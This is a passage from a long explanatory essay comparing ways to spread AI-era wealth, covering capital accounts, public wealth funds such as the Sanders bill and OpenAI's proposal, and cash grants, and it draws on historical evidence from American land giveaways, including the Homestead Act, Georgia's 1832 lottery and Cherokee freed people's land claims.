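| $1,000 at birth, plus $5,000 at the end of every year (Trump Account, filled to the limit) | $143,069 |

The $2,407 could pay for a short training course or a used car. If invested for income, it would yield about $120 a year. A child whose family contributes the maximum every year would have 59 times as much, so accounts meant to broaden ownership could widen the gap between children. The largest deposit Hamilton and Darity propose would give the poorest children about as much as a Trump Account that receives the maximum contribution every year.

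Waiting longer helps, but less than the official projections suggest. The government's calculator shows a single $1,000 growing to $243,000 by age 55, which Tronco notes would take returns of more than 10% a year for 55 years. At 5% after inflation, it would grow to about $14,600. Compound growth works, but $1,000 is too little to start with if wages are going to disappear.

### Universal basic capital

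The Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, wants to build on such accounts. Its founder Nicolas Berggruen and senior adviser Nathan Gardels object to basic income partly because it would leave ownership unchanged. They also think it would divide society into givers and takers, whereas owners of a common stake would work toward the same goals. They call their approach "pre-distribution" because people would own assets before inequality arose.

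Berggruen and Gardels' best example is Australia, where employers have had to pay into workers' investment accounts since 1992. The accounts now hold about $4.2 trillion, more than the country's annual output. Berggruen and Gardels credit them with helping to raise average wealth to $550,000 per adult, though an average doesn't show how much people at the bottom have. The contributions come out of pay, so someone who never finds a job gets none. Berggruen and Gardels recognise this, and note that tax breaks for saving would do little for the half of Americans who have less than $500 in savings. The state would have to make the first deposit.

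One proposal is for technology companies to fund the stakes, since the public's data made their products possible. This resembles Paine's ground-rent, with data in place of land. Consultants estimated that a 1% tax on large companies' data-dependent revenue in California would have raised $434 million a year, based on 2021 figures. That is about $11 per resident, so the rate would have to be far higher to fund a meaningful stake.

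Gardels proposes a larger version in *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around*, published in the institute's magazine, Noema. The biggest technology companies would pay an annual levy in shares, worth about 1% of their market value, to keep the $1,000 deposits going after 2028. Gardels does not consider the plan socialist because the state would only collect the shares and pass them on to personal accounts. The levy would still take wealth from existing shareholders, as a tax does.

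AI companies may prefer to share their wealth on their own terms. *Billionaires are giving your kid stock. Should you say thank you?* (Brady, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a fund for the public benefit. The company owns the fund and its leaders can decide how to use the money, so no member of the public would have their own stake.

### A locked account for voters

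Gardels also reports a plan from a brainstorming session with technology leaders. Public companies above a certain size would give shares worth 2% of their value to a sovereign wealth fund each year. Every adult American would get an account that tracks the stock market, on condition that they "actively vote in elections". They could not withdraw from it for at least 20 years, after which withdrawals would be free of capital gains tax.

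The plan combines a condition on behaviour with a long holding period. Its supporters want people to have a stake in the system and some responsibility for it. Owners with decades to wait might vote with the economy's long-term health in mind. But they might also vote against anything that would lower share prices, including taxes on the companies and AI safety rules.

The voting condition would probably exclude many people who most need capital. About a third of eligible Americans did not vote in the 2024 presidential election, and poorer citizens vote less than richer ones. Some states also bar people with criminal convictions from voting, so they could not meet the condition. Paying people to vote in federal elections is a crime, so Congress would have to make an exception. Gardels doesn't say how many elections a person could miss and still qualify.

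The 20-year lock also suits some voters much better than others. A 21-year-old could use the money at 41, but a 70-year-old would have to wait until 90. A worker who lost a job to automation in the second year could not use the growing account to pay rent.

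## The case for paying an income instead: public funds and tax-financed cash

A regular income would help that worker pay the rent from the first month. Two groups of reformers want to provide one, either as a social dividend from a public fund or as cash from taxes. Neither plan would give people personal title to an asset, so the state wouldn't need rules to stop them from selling one.

### Meade's income without management

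The idea of a social dividend comes from socialists who wanted to keep markets. Oskar Lange proposed one in 1936, according to the People's Policy Project's *Social Wealth Fund for America*. The British economist James Meade took up the idea in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964). He feared that automation would concentrate income among the owners of a few very profitable industries, while wages fell and many people ended up as servants.

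Meade wanted the state to own a large share of the country's productive assets and use the returns to make incomes more equal. But he doubted that it should run particular firms (O'Neill and White, 2019, *James Meade, public ownership, and the idea of a citizens' trust*). When Britain nationalised its coal mines and railways after the war, the state took over the management and compensated the owners with bonds, so much of any profit was paid out as interest. Meade wanted the state to collect the income and leave management to others, a reversal he called "Topsy Turvy Nationalization" (openDemocracy, *Citizen ownership*). In his later writing, everyone would receive an equal, unconditional dividend (Van Trier, *From James Meade's 'Social Dividend' to 'State Bonus'*).

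He made an exception for monopolies, where he thought price controls or even public management might sometimes be the right remedy. The exception could matter a lot if a few companies came to dominate AI.

### Roemer's coupons

The American economist John Roemer wanted citizens to hold shares themselves but not to sell them for cash. His 1994 book proposed two kinds of money, as the Havens Wright Center's *Equal Shares* (1994) explains. People would buy goods with ordinary money and company shares with coupons, and nobody could legally trade one for the other. Each citizen would get an equal allotment of coupons on becoming an adult. According to Robin Hahnel's review, *A Future for Socialism*, citizens could exchange shares in one company for shares in another, but not for money or goods. At death, their shares would go back to the state.

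The two currencies enforce a lifelong holding condition. If shares traded for dollars, poor people would sell them to rich people to cover needs such as rent, and ownership would soon be concentrated again. In a coupon market, rich people couldn't use their dollars to buy shares. Share prices would still rise and fall with a company's prospects, so they would show which managers were doing well, and banks with large blocks of shares would monitor management.

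In *Roemer and Market Socialism*, Wonnell (1998) argues that the scheme would give firms, shareholders and officials perverse incentives. One possible example is a woman of 80 who can't leave her coupons to her children, and so would gain if a company sold its factories and paid out the proceeds as a dividend. Enough shareholders like her could strip a sound business unless a regulator stopped them. A public fund avoids this problem because it has no reason to prefer money now to money in thirty years, although the politicians who oversee it may have one.

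### Corneo's argument from pooled risk

Giacomo Corneo, an economist at the Free University of Berlin, proposes that the state buy shares on the open market to build an international portfolio. In *Inequality, Public Wealth, and the Federal Shareholder*, Corneo (2016) imagines a fund worth half of a country's annual output that returns 7% a year. It could distribute 3.5% of output, about $2,000 per American at the time, which Corneo says nobody could live on. On 2012 figures, the payment would have cut the share of Americans below the official poverty line from 9.3% to 6.1%.

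Corneo (2022) argues in *Progressive Sovereign Wealth Funds* that the state can usefully invest even for people who could buy an index fund themselves, because many of them don't hold the mix of assets that suits them. More than half of households own no shares, even in countries with highly developed financial markets. Many who pick their own shares choose badly, and the typical American household that buys individual stocks holds only two or three. If everyone already held the mix that suited them, a government that borrowed to buy shares on their behalf would change nothing, because they would sell the same amount of their own.

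A standard approximation shows why people who own no shares would gain from a fund even if they dislike risk. If the fund holds D dollars of shares per person, the yearly benefit to each is about

D × m − ½ × a × D² × v

Here m is the average return above the government's borrowing cost, v is the variance of that return (a measure of how much it fluctuates), and a is the strength of the person's dislike of risk. The first term grows in proportion to D and the second in proportion to its square, so a small enough fund is worth having whenever shares return more on average than the government pays to borrow. The benefit peaks when D equals m/(a × v) and falls beyond that, so the more volatile the shares, the smaller the best fund.

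In Corneo's model, workers gain and savers lose nothing. If government borrowing pushed up interest rates, a tax on savers' extra interest would cover the cost. But the size of the gain depends on low interest rates. Corneo assumed that a government with a top credit rating could borrow at close to zero and earn close to 7%. If it had to pay 4%, its margin on each borrowed dollar would fall from about seven cents to three, and the risk would be no lower.

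Corneo also objects to turning everyone into a small capitalist because people's time is short, and few wish they had spent more of it reading financial news. He adds that schemes relying on individual initiative tend to reach those who need them least. A 2004 study he cites found that about 41% of households in the richest fifth of Americans joined subsidised retirement plans, compared with 3% in the poorest fifth. His objection about time is weaker for accounts that hold an index fund by default, since owners can ignore them for decades. Unequal participation is a stronger objection, as the early sign-ups for Trump Accounts showed.

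A passive fund would not change who controls companies. Corneo therefore proposes a second body, the "Federal Shareholder", to buy 51% of selected companies that the fund had found to be badly run. The other 49% would keep trading, so that the share price could be used to judge the managers. The Federal Shareholder would be about as independent as a central bank, and could lay off workers even if the government objected. Its only instruction would be to maximise profit. Corneo thinks social goals make managers' objectives too vague and changeable for anyone to hold them to account, and that laws on pollution or working conditions should apply equally to every firm. How far public control should spread would depend on whether these companies outperformed private ones.

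### The terms of Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont makes the opposite choice on almost every point. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the Senate in June 2026, would create a fund that takes shares without paying for them, holds only AI companies and uses its votes to pursue social goals. The justification, which resembles Paine's, is that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, so the public should own part of the result.

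The main terms are:

- The bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, the chips and computers in them, advanced robots, or AI models whose training took at least 10^25 calculations.
- Each company would issue new shares to the fund until the fund held 50%. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, so existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. The fund would also get matching shares whenever the company issued more, for instance to pay employees.
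- Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off the AI part.
- Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would choose them from lists drawn up by the leaders of the House and Senate, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance.

The fund would get as many new shares in each class as already exist, so it would also hold half of any shares that carry extra votes. A founder with 82% of the votes, as Musk has at SpaceX, would keep 41%. With half the votes, the fund would usually win, because some of the other shareholders don't vote.

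The commission would use these votes to put as many representatives as it could on each company's board. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of profits, and nobody could sue them for it. Corneo warns against this kind of arrangement. A director could justify closing a loss-making office by citing solvency, or keeping it open by citing worker welfare.

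The goals could also clash with the bill's limits. In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders said of AI that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". But the bill forbids the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in any way that coordinates how they compete. Voting to delay new models at every leading company might well break that rule, while delaying them at only one would send its customers to the others.

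The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, minus running costs. Sanders's office expects this to provide more than $1,000 a person at first, but Congress would still have to pass a law to release the money, and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead of cheques.

The bill also doesn't explain where the cash would come from. Under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell shares, and young companies often pay no dividends. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have struggled to turn a profit while spending enormous sums on computers. The commission could choose to sell some shares, which would shrink the public's stake, or press the companies to pay out money they wanted to invest.

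Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, though the general idea has supporters in both parties and in the industry.

### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

OpenAI had proposed a milder version in April. According to the passage Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, its Public Wealth Fund would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in the growth that AI brings. The fund could hold a diversified mix of AI companies and firms that adopt their products, and "could" distribute the returns directly to citizens. It is closer to Corneo's fund than to Sanders's.

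OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". Policymakers and AI companies would work out together how to finance the fund. The proposal doesn't specify the fund's size, its payout rule, how its managers would be chosen or who would vote its shares. Altman has been more specific elsewhere, suggesting that companies above a certain value hand over shares worth 2.5% of that value every year.

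A more concrete offer emerged in the summer. OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares if the other leading American AI developers did the same, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, its stake would be worth about $43 billion, or roughly $125 per American. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reported that none of the other companies had indicated they would join. The shares might also end up in Trump Accounts, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). They would then be personal property rather than a public fund.

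### The presumption in favour of cash

A public fund that never votes its shares works much like a tax. If the state owns half of every company, it receives half of every dividend, and a 50% tax on dividends would bring in the same amount. Supporters of cash would raise the money through taxes, leave the companies alone, and let people decide what to do with their payments.

Trammell and Ho compare the choice between a basic income and capital grants to the one between cash and food stamps. They point out that people could use a basic income to buy bonds, non-voting shares, slightly more expensive voting shares, or a family farm. People could also buy no capital and trust that the next payment would arrive.

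Taking that choice away can make a grant worth less to the person who gets it. Suppose the government gives a woman $1,000 in shares that she can't sell for five years, and they grow by 5% a year after inflation, to $1,276. If she has credit-card debt that costs her 20% a year after inflation, $513 in cash would do her as much good, because paying off $513 of debt now would save her $1,276 in five years. The ban on selling removes almost half of the grant's value to her and saves the government nothing. Cash also doesn't require officials to decide whether a course or a business plan qualifies.

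Trammell and Ho's three reasons for giving people shares anyway have to outweigh these drawbacks. Trammell and Ho don't say how much weight each reason deserves.

### Poor saving decisions

Corneo's evidence shows that people save and invest badly, which is a better argument against grants that people can sell than against a regular income. Someone who wastes January's payment gets another in February, and she can't spend future payments early unless a lender advances money against them. Trammell and Ho note that the government could forbid such loans, as US law already does for Social Security. A basic income with that rule would protect people from their own mistakes about as well as locked shares would.

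Saving would still matter, because the payments might stop. Trammell and Ho suggest that people may save too little because they are used to being able to work for a living and rely on the state for support. If so, they would be unprepared for the one event that could ruin them. The strength of this argument therefore depends on how likely governments are to stop paying.

### Concentrated control

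The case for cash is weakest where one person's choice affects everyone else. If voting shares cost 2% more than shares without votes, an ordinary buyer has little reason to pay extra, since her few votes would change nothing. Other ordinary buyers reason the same way, so control stays with the largest owners. Trammell and Ho worry that in a world of self-replicating drones, the richest people could turn their wealth into political power or force. They compare widespread ownership of capital to widespread ownership of guns, which the American Founders thought would protect the owners' neighbours as well as the owners.

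Giving everyone voting shares would not solve this. Small shareholders have little reason to study a company's affairs or to pay extra for a vote, and if they own index funds, the fund managers vote for them. A public fund could vote on everybody's behalf. Trammell and Ho think an assertive, democratically run fund might give citizens more control over companies than scattered personal holdings would. Such a fund would also give politicians more control, which some people fear as much as control by billionaires. Strict competition law and limits on political donations could curb owners' power without giving anyone shares, unless the owners already had too much influence over the legislature.

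### Economies of scale

An ordinary saver can now invest in the whole stock market for a tiny annual fee, so a public fund has little cost advantage there. Its advantage is larger with private companies, which often accept money only from big investors. OpenAI reached a valuation of $852 billion without selling shares on the stock market, and people who could invest only in listed companies had no direct share in that growth. Trammell and Ho think that if such advantages were strong enough, managing small investors' wealth could become a natural monopoly, a service that one provider supplies more cheaply than several.

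That would be a good reason to have one large public investor, but not to give people personal title to the shares. The fund could invest on a large scale and pay its returns in cash, with no conditions.

### What people could do if the money stopped

The differences between the options on Trammell and Ho's scale of control matter most if somebody tries to end the payments.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What people could do if payments stopped |
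|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Rich owners, by choice | Appeal to the donors |
| Universal basic income (UBI) | The government, from taxes | Vote for a government that would resume them |
| Public wealth fund | The government, from returns on shares it owns | Vote for a government that would resume them, using shares the state still owned |
| Universal basic capital (UBC) | Companies, directly to shareholders | Use their rights as shareholders, or go to court |
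| UBC with kill switches | Companies, directly to shareholders | Shut down the machines they own |

Philanthropy could conceivably provide the public with an income if robot owners valued one another's cooperation and made it conditional on each of them giving money to the rest of the population every year. Taxation already works a little like this. Rich people have a reason to comply because those who cheat face a legal system that other rich people's taxes help to fund. But a quarrel or a new bargain among the owners could end the donations, and the public would have no say. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on philanthropy.

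### State control of companies

The most common objection to public funds is that governments make bad owners. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that Sanders's plan would give the state major control over AI companies and a motive never to let them fail. His bill bars the fund from bailing out a failing company, but Congress could still rescue one with other money, and would be under pressure to do so if every voter's dividend depended on it. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that the bill would override company bylaws and the board or shareholder votes normally needed to issue new shares.

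A government that owns shares may also regulate too gently. Axios points out that even a 5% stake would give the administration a financial interest in decisions about whether to restrict the release of an OpenAI model. Zuckerman suspects that the companies are partly seeking protection from regulation and competition. If a 5% stake led to weaker safety rules, the harm to the public could outweigh the income from the shares.

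Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that the important question is whether the public gets any say in how a handful of companies reshape work and public debate. They credit public ownership of all or part of Volkswagen, Renault and British Steel with limiting the transfer of jobs abroad. They also cite the 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel that the Trump administration took in 2025, which by July 2026 was worth five times what the government had paid. The Intel stake shows that a government can make money on shares, but one good investment is little evidence of how it would use control. Keeping jobs at home is also the kind of social goal that Corneo would leave to general laws.

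Meade's separation of income from management avoids most of these problems. A fund that doesn't vote its shares can't interfere in how companies are run, although the government that owns it still profits from lenient regulation. Corneo proposes an independent manager and a low limit on domestic shares, possibly zero. A government whose fund held only foreign companies would have no financial reason to regulate domestic ones leniently. Under that restriction, a U.S. fund could own very few of the leading AI companies.

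### Dependence on one industry

Sanders's fund would hold only AI and robotics companies. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) argues that AI and robotics are too different from the industries behind Norway's and Alaska's funds for the comparison to work. Norway's fund makes the country less dependent on oil by investing the proceeds in thousands of companies around the world, whereas Sanders's fund would make the public more dependent on AI and robotics.

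Sanders's office replies that if share prices fell, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the public would own half of the companies and so would bear half of the loss in value. A payout set at 5% of market value would shrink in proportion.

A better reply is that concentration in AI shares may be useful. Corneo notes that a fund can make household incomes steadier if its shares do well when the rest of the economy does badly. AI shares might rise most if machines replace workers and fall if people keep their jobs, so a fund that held them would work as insurance against automation. The insurance could fail if AI replaced workers but competition kept AI companies' profits low, or if a crash in AI shares caused a recession. OpenAI's suggestion of holding both AI companies and the firms that use AI would cover the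 first case better, since the gains might go to those firms.

### Dependence on future governments

A basic income and a social dividend both depend on the government continuing to pay. Trammell and Ho's point that rich countries already support their elderly applies to both. A fund adds some security because the state owns the assets and doesn't need to collect a new tax each year, but politicians can still spend the returns on something else, as Sanders's bill would allow.

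Owning shares personally doesn't remove the risk either. A government willing to stop a basic income could also tax dividends heavily or seize accounts, and shareholders would need independent courts to protect them. Still, taking shares from named owners is conspicuous, while a legislature can reduce a payment in an ordinary budget without taking any shares. Alaska's dividend, for example, fell from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

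## Did free land make lasting owners?

Alaska's legislature sets the size of the dividend each year, whereas homesteaders received title to their land once, and later budgets could not shrink the grant. But a family can lose a farm to drought or debt, or sell it, so supporters of the homestead model need evidence that recipients still had the land, or something as valuable, years later. Governments in nineteenth-century America gave land away on several terms, and economists have since used census records to follow the recipients and their children.

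### How many claims ended in ownership

Roughly half of the claims under the Homestead Act of 1862 ended in title. Williams (2000), in *The Homestead Act*, counts about 3 million applications between 1863 and 1939 and almost 1.5 million households that received title, to a total of 246 million acres. The National Park Service counts about 4 million claims and 270 million acres, a tenth of the country's land, over the Act's whole life. It states that more than half of homesteaders succeeded, but Mattheis and Raz (2021), in *There's No Such Thing As Free Land*, put the number of successful claimants at 1.6 million, which suggests a rate of 40% when divided by the Park Service's count of claims.

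Williams gives three reasons why unfinished homestead claims overstate failure, though nobody knows by how much. A settler who failed on one plot could try another, so someone who got title on the third attempt left two failed claims but still became an owner. Settlers who bought their land early also became owners, but never filed a final homestead entry. And some claimants never wanted a farm. Companies hired them to file claims, then stripped the land of timber or minerals.

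Williams, who later published as Trina Shanks, also estimated how many living Americans descend from successful homesteaders. An essay reposted by Blackstone Today (2018) puts the number at about 46 million adults in 2000, or some 30 for every title. The National Park Service says 93 million descendants are alive today. The method starts from the number of titles and assumes how many children each generation had, rather than tracing individual families, so small differences in the assumptions compound. If each descendant has 2.5 surviving children, a homesteader has 39 great-great-grandchildren, but if each has three, the number is 81. Marriages between descendants of different homesteaders also complicate the count.

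These figures measure how many families the Act reached, which is impressive under any of the assumptions, but not whether ownership lasted. A woman whose great-grandfather lost his farm to a bank in 1893 is counted the same as a woman who still lives on her great-grandfather's farm.

### Why claimants gave up

Land was a small part of the cost of starting a farm. At the government's usual price, 160 acres cost $200, while Williams cites one estimate that a settler needed another $600 to $1,000 to start farming. Free land saved settlers at most a quarter of the total. Those who borrowed the rest often paid exorbitant interest, and one bad crop could ruin them.

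Distance made this worse. Farmers who already lived in the West gained most from the Act because they knew the land and could claim the best plot nearby. A labourer from an eastern city had to pay the fare west and then choose among places he had never seen, sometimes paying an agent for advice.

Later claimants also got worse land. A second, larger wave of homesteading followed the depression of the 1890s, across the higher and drier plains of Colorado, Montana and North Dakota, according to Prairie Public (2024). Applications peaked at 794,513 in the decade from 1900. West of the 100th meridian, which runs through the middle of Nebraska, there was too little rain for ordinary farming. Congress eventually adjusted the acreage and the period of residence for these areas, but a claim there was still much riskier than one in eastern Kansas. Corn and wheat prices fell after the First World War,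 drought followed, and many homesteaders left. NPS History also lists prairie fires, hail, grasshoppers and "crushing loneliness" among the hardships.

### The dispute over how much the Act mattered

For much of the twentieth century, historians thought poorly of the Homestead Act. Students used to learn that railroads and others had taken the good land, that most farmers had to buy theirs, that most homesteaders failed, and that many who succeeded had cheated (Prairie Public, 2018). The historian Fred Shannon estimated that homesteads accounted for less than a sixth of new farms. Paul Gates argued that small settlers were short of capital, and that "frontier estate builders" probably outbid them or bought them out. Jeremy Atack later found that the share of Midwestern farm workers who were landless was about the same in 1880 as in 1860, though it might have risen without the Act.

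Richard Edwards, Jacob Friefeld and Rebecca Wingo answered these critics in *Homesteading the Plains* (2017). According to an extract in Far Outliers' *Better Statistics on Homesteading* (2023), farmland in seventeen western states grew by 231 million acres between 1860 and 1900, and homesteaders claimed 76 million acres, or 33.1% of the increase. They also estimated that no more than 8.5% of claims in their study area were fraudulent, far below the half that some critics had alleged.

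A third seems a fair estimate of the Act's share of new farmland, though slightly high because it includes claims still in progress in 1900, some of which must have failed. That share makes the Act a major programme, but people bought the other two thirds or acquired it in other ways. Even a perfect count of farms in 1900 would be little evidence of who owned them in 1920.

Gates, although a critic, found that settlers who filed for a homestead were less likely to lose their land than those who bought a similar plot from a private owner. Another historical study, which Mattheis and Raz cite, found that homesteaders who survived the first five years stayed on their land longer than farmers who had bought theirs. Supporters of an earning condition would hope for that result, but it may also appear if the condition did not make anyone more likely to stay, because five hard years drive out the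 people most likely to leave.

### What the residence rule did to places

The best test of the rule comes from southern Kansas, where a straight boundary separated land that settlers had to buy from land they could homestead. Between 1865 and 1870, the Osage ceded the land on one side to the federal government, which was to sell it for their benefit. Settlers who bought there got title at once. On the other side, settlers could homestead a plot of the same size for free and get title after five years. The Osage land was also open only to actual settlers, so the two sides did not differ in whether speculators could get land.

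Mattheis and Raz compare places just on either side of the line. In 1990, house values and rents were about half a standard deviation lower on the homestead side, a sizeable gap. (A standard deviation measures how much places typically differ from the average.) They estimate that homesteading an extra tenth of an area's land lowered its income per person in 2000 by 0.18 standard deviations. A second method, which uses counties along the whole frontier of 1862, gives an estimate of 0.13 standard deviations. They find no effect on the eastern stretch of the line, where settlers had bought most of the land before the Act existed, which suggests the line itself was not the cause.

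Their explanation is that the rule selected for farmers. People with no better trade gave up the least by farming for the required five years, and skilled farmers were the most likely to complete them. In 1880, more people worked in agriculture on the homestead side of the line than on the other side. By 1900, when the homesteaders had title and no longer had to farm, the difference had faded. It returned after 1910, as the region moved into manufacturing and services and the homesteaders and their descendants were slower to follow. Firms and new migrants preferred the other side, and by 1940 wages on the homestead side were 0.35 standard deviations lower.

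This evidence is about places rather than families, so it leaves out descendants who moved away, such as a homesteader's granddaughter who became a dentist in Chicago, even though the Act may have helped them. Buyers of Osage land also needed money, so they may have started out richer. If they did, part of the gap comes from the price rather than the residence rule. Even so, a five-year condition seems to have shaped local economies for more than a century.

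### Georgia's land lottery

In 1832, thirty years before the Homestead Act, Georgia gave away land with almost no conditions. It held a lottery for the Cherokee territory in the northwest of the state. Nearly every white man aged 18 or over who had lived in Georgia for three years took part. Officials put about 85,000 names in one drum and 18,309 slips, each describing a 160-acre parcel, in another, with enough blanks to make the numbers equal. They drew from both drums at once. A winner paid $18 to register his claim. He never had to visit the land and could sell the claim immediately.

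Because chance picked the winners, later differences between winners and losers should be due to the prize. In *Up from Poverty?*, Bleakley and Ferrie (2012) identified 14,306 men in the 1850 census who had probably been eligible, based on where and when their children were born. They matched 1,758 of these men (12%) by name to the published list of winners. More than a fifth of the tickets won, so some winners must have ended up in the comparison group, which would make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

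Eighteen years after the draw, winners were about $700 richer on average. That was close to the median wealth of the men in the sample and almost five years' earnings for an unskilled labourer. It was also about what a parcel was worth in 1850, so the average winner had kept his prize, or its value, but had not added to it.

The poorest third of winners, however, were as poor as the poorest third of losers. Almost all of the gain was in the upper half of the distribution. Bleakley and Ferrie were looking for a poverty trap, in which people stay poor only because they lack the capital to start anything. The prize could have turned a landless labourer into a farmer of ordinary means, so if lack of capital had been the main obstacle, the poorest men should have gained most. They conclude that people differ in their ability to hold on to wealth, whether through impatience, reckless risk-taking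 or a lack of the skills to run a farm.

That conclusion is plausible but not proven. The study compares two distributions and can't show what any one man would have owned had he lost, so the poor winners of 1850 would not necessarily have been poor anyway. The census also recorded only land and enslaved people as wealth, so it would miss the gains of a winner who had used the money to pay off debts or buy cattle. Other winners kept part of their wealth in human beings, since by 1840 winners owned one more enslaved person on average than losers did.

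Bleakley and Ferrie (2010), in *Shocking Behavior*, then looked at the winners' families and found no lasting benefit. Winners had slightly more children but were no more likely to send them to school. They traced 12,235 sons to the 1870 census and 14,963 to the 1880 census. The winners' sons were not detectably richer, more literate or in better jobs than the losers' sons. Grandchildren of winners were no more literate, and were 1 to 3 percentage points less likely to attend school. The sons' wealth did not differ in 1860 either, so the Civil War does not explain the result.

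If a winner had divided his gain among his children, each would have had about $140 more. The 1870 data can't firmly rule out a gain that small, but they do rule out the larger gain each would have had if the money had earned more than about 3% a year.

Some winners did invest in their children. Wiley Webb, an illiterate maker of spinning wheels and chairs, won a plot in a companion lottery for land thought to contain gold. He auctioned it within days for $10,000 and announced that he would educate his children. An acquaintance reported some years later that he was doing so. But Webb's prize was worth about fourteen times as much as an ordinary one.

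### Free land in the Cherokee Nation

The Cherokee whom Georgia expelled settled in what is now Oklahoma. Some held Black people in slavery there, and the Nation joined the Confederacy in 1861. After the war, the United States forced the Nation to make its former slaves citizens, with the same right as other citizens to claim unused public land. Freed people elsewhere in the South got no such right. This difference let the economist Melinda Miller estimate what "forty acres and a mule" might have achieved.

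Cherokee law had a use condition of its own. A citizen claimed land by fencing and using it, and could take as much as he or she could use. The owner could sell, mortgage or bequeath the land, but only to other citizens, and kept it as long as the family didn't abandon it.

Miller (2010), in *Free Land and Black Property Ownership*, compares the gap between Black and other households in the Cherokee Nation with the same gap in the former Confederate states. These were the shares of male household heads who owned a farm in 1880:

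| Place | Black | Not Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokee Nation | 67.8% | 70.4% | 2.6 points |
| South | 12.3% | 52.1% | 39.8 points |

Fourteen years after they could first claim land, Black men in the Cherokee Nation were almost as likely as their neighbours to own a farm, and more than five times as likely as Black men in the South. The southern figures are estimates that combine two samples, but the difference is too large for that to matter. Black farmers in the Nation owned about 25 acres on average, compared with 9 in the South, where most were tenants or sharecroppers.

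The advantage lasted at least until 1900. Miller traced 789 of the freed people to that year's census. In Black farming households, 90% of adults in the Cherokee Nation lived in a home the family owned, compared with 28% in the South. Black people in the Nation had also made more long-term investments. In 1880 they were more likely than Black southerners to have planted fruit trees, which take years to bear and are worth little to a tenant who may have to leave. According to the Hoover Institution's *Forty Acres and (No) Mule Reduced Racial Inequality* (2022), Black adults in the Nation began with lower literacy than those in the South but had overtaken them by 1900, and their children were more likely to attend school.

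The Cherokee Nation did not assign land by lottery, so this comparison is weaker than Georgia's. It assumes the Nation and the South were alike except for their land policy. Before the war, livestock wealth per person was similar, at $123 in the Nation and $119 in the South. The Cherokee did not adopt the policy out of goodwill, and freed people in the Nation complained to a Senate committee of violence, unfair trials and poor schools, much as Black southerners did. But the Nation had plenty of unclaimed land, and federal officials gave its freed people farm tools and seed and stopped others from driving them off their claims. Miller measures the combined effect of the land, supplies and protection, not the effect of the land alone.

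### Why Georgia and the Cherokee Nation differ

The winners in Georgia were free white men, who already had every legal advantage in the state. The Cherokee freed people had started with nothing, and land let them escape sharecropping. An extra farm may do much more for a family that could not have managed without it.

Evidence from the neighbouring Creek Nation supports this. In the early 1900s, every Creek citizen, including people formerly enslaved there and their descendants, received 160 acres. Drillers then found oil under a few of the plots. Sarah Rector, a farmer's daughter who owned one of them, was reportedly earning $300 a day at the age of 11. *Black Gold* (Villarreal, 2025) compares Black landowners who had oil with those who did not, and finds that the two groups looked alike beforehand, which makes the oil close to a lottery.

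Young people with oil money stayed in school longer and moved into office jobs. In 1920 they were no more likely than others to own a home, and many seem to have chosen to rent in towns with better schools and work. By 1940 they were more likely to own one. Everyone in the comparison already had land, so this is evidence about money rather than farms. The sums could also be far larger than any current proposal would pay. Still, the Georgia result does not hold for all windfalls. Villarreal also notes a contrary finding that descendants of freed people who lost their savings when the Freedmen's Bank failed in 1874 did about as well as descendants of those who had not.

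### The Southern Homestead Act

Congress tried once to give land to freed people in the South. The Southern Homestead Act of 1866 opened public land in Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Louisiana and Mississippi, about a third of all the land in those states. By October 1869 it had received only 11,633 applications. About 4,000 came from Black applicants, equal to 0.27% of the Black population of the five states, and many of those claims failed. Congress repealed the Act in 1876.

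Miller describes the obstacles applicants faced. They had to apply in person at a land office, usually in the state capital, and Mississippi had no office until August 1868. Maps were old or missing, so applicants might have to hire a surveyor to find their own plots. The land was often far from friends and relatives, and white neighbours could be hostile. Some families got transport and a month's food, but they had to find seed, tools, animals and the rest of their food themselves, in years when crops failed. Blackstone Today reports that labour contracts bound many freed people until 1 January 1867, the day their special benefits under the Act ended, and that those who left early could be put on a chain gang.

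Florida shows that a little support could make a large difference. Officials there promised food to Black homesteaders who fenced at least ten acres by April 1868, and about 3,000 of the 4,000 Black applications came from that state. In July Congress decided to shut down the agency that supplied the food, and many of the homesteads failed.

By the end, nearly 28,000 people had received land under the Act, of whom 4,000 to 5,500 were Black. The year Congress passed it, freed people in the Cherokee Nation won their right to claim land. They too had to work the land to keep it, but they also had seed, tools, land close by and officials who protected their claims.

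### Whose land it was

All of this land had belonged to Native nations. In Georgia, the Cherokee were farming more than 19,000 acres of the lottery territory when the state distributed it. They fought the eviction in court for years, and in 1838 the government expelled them on the forced march known as the Trail of Tears. Cherokee freed people later claimed land within the territory to which the survivors had moved.

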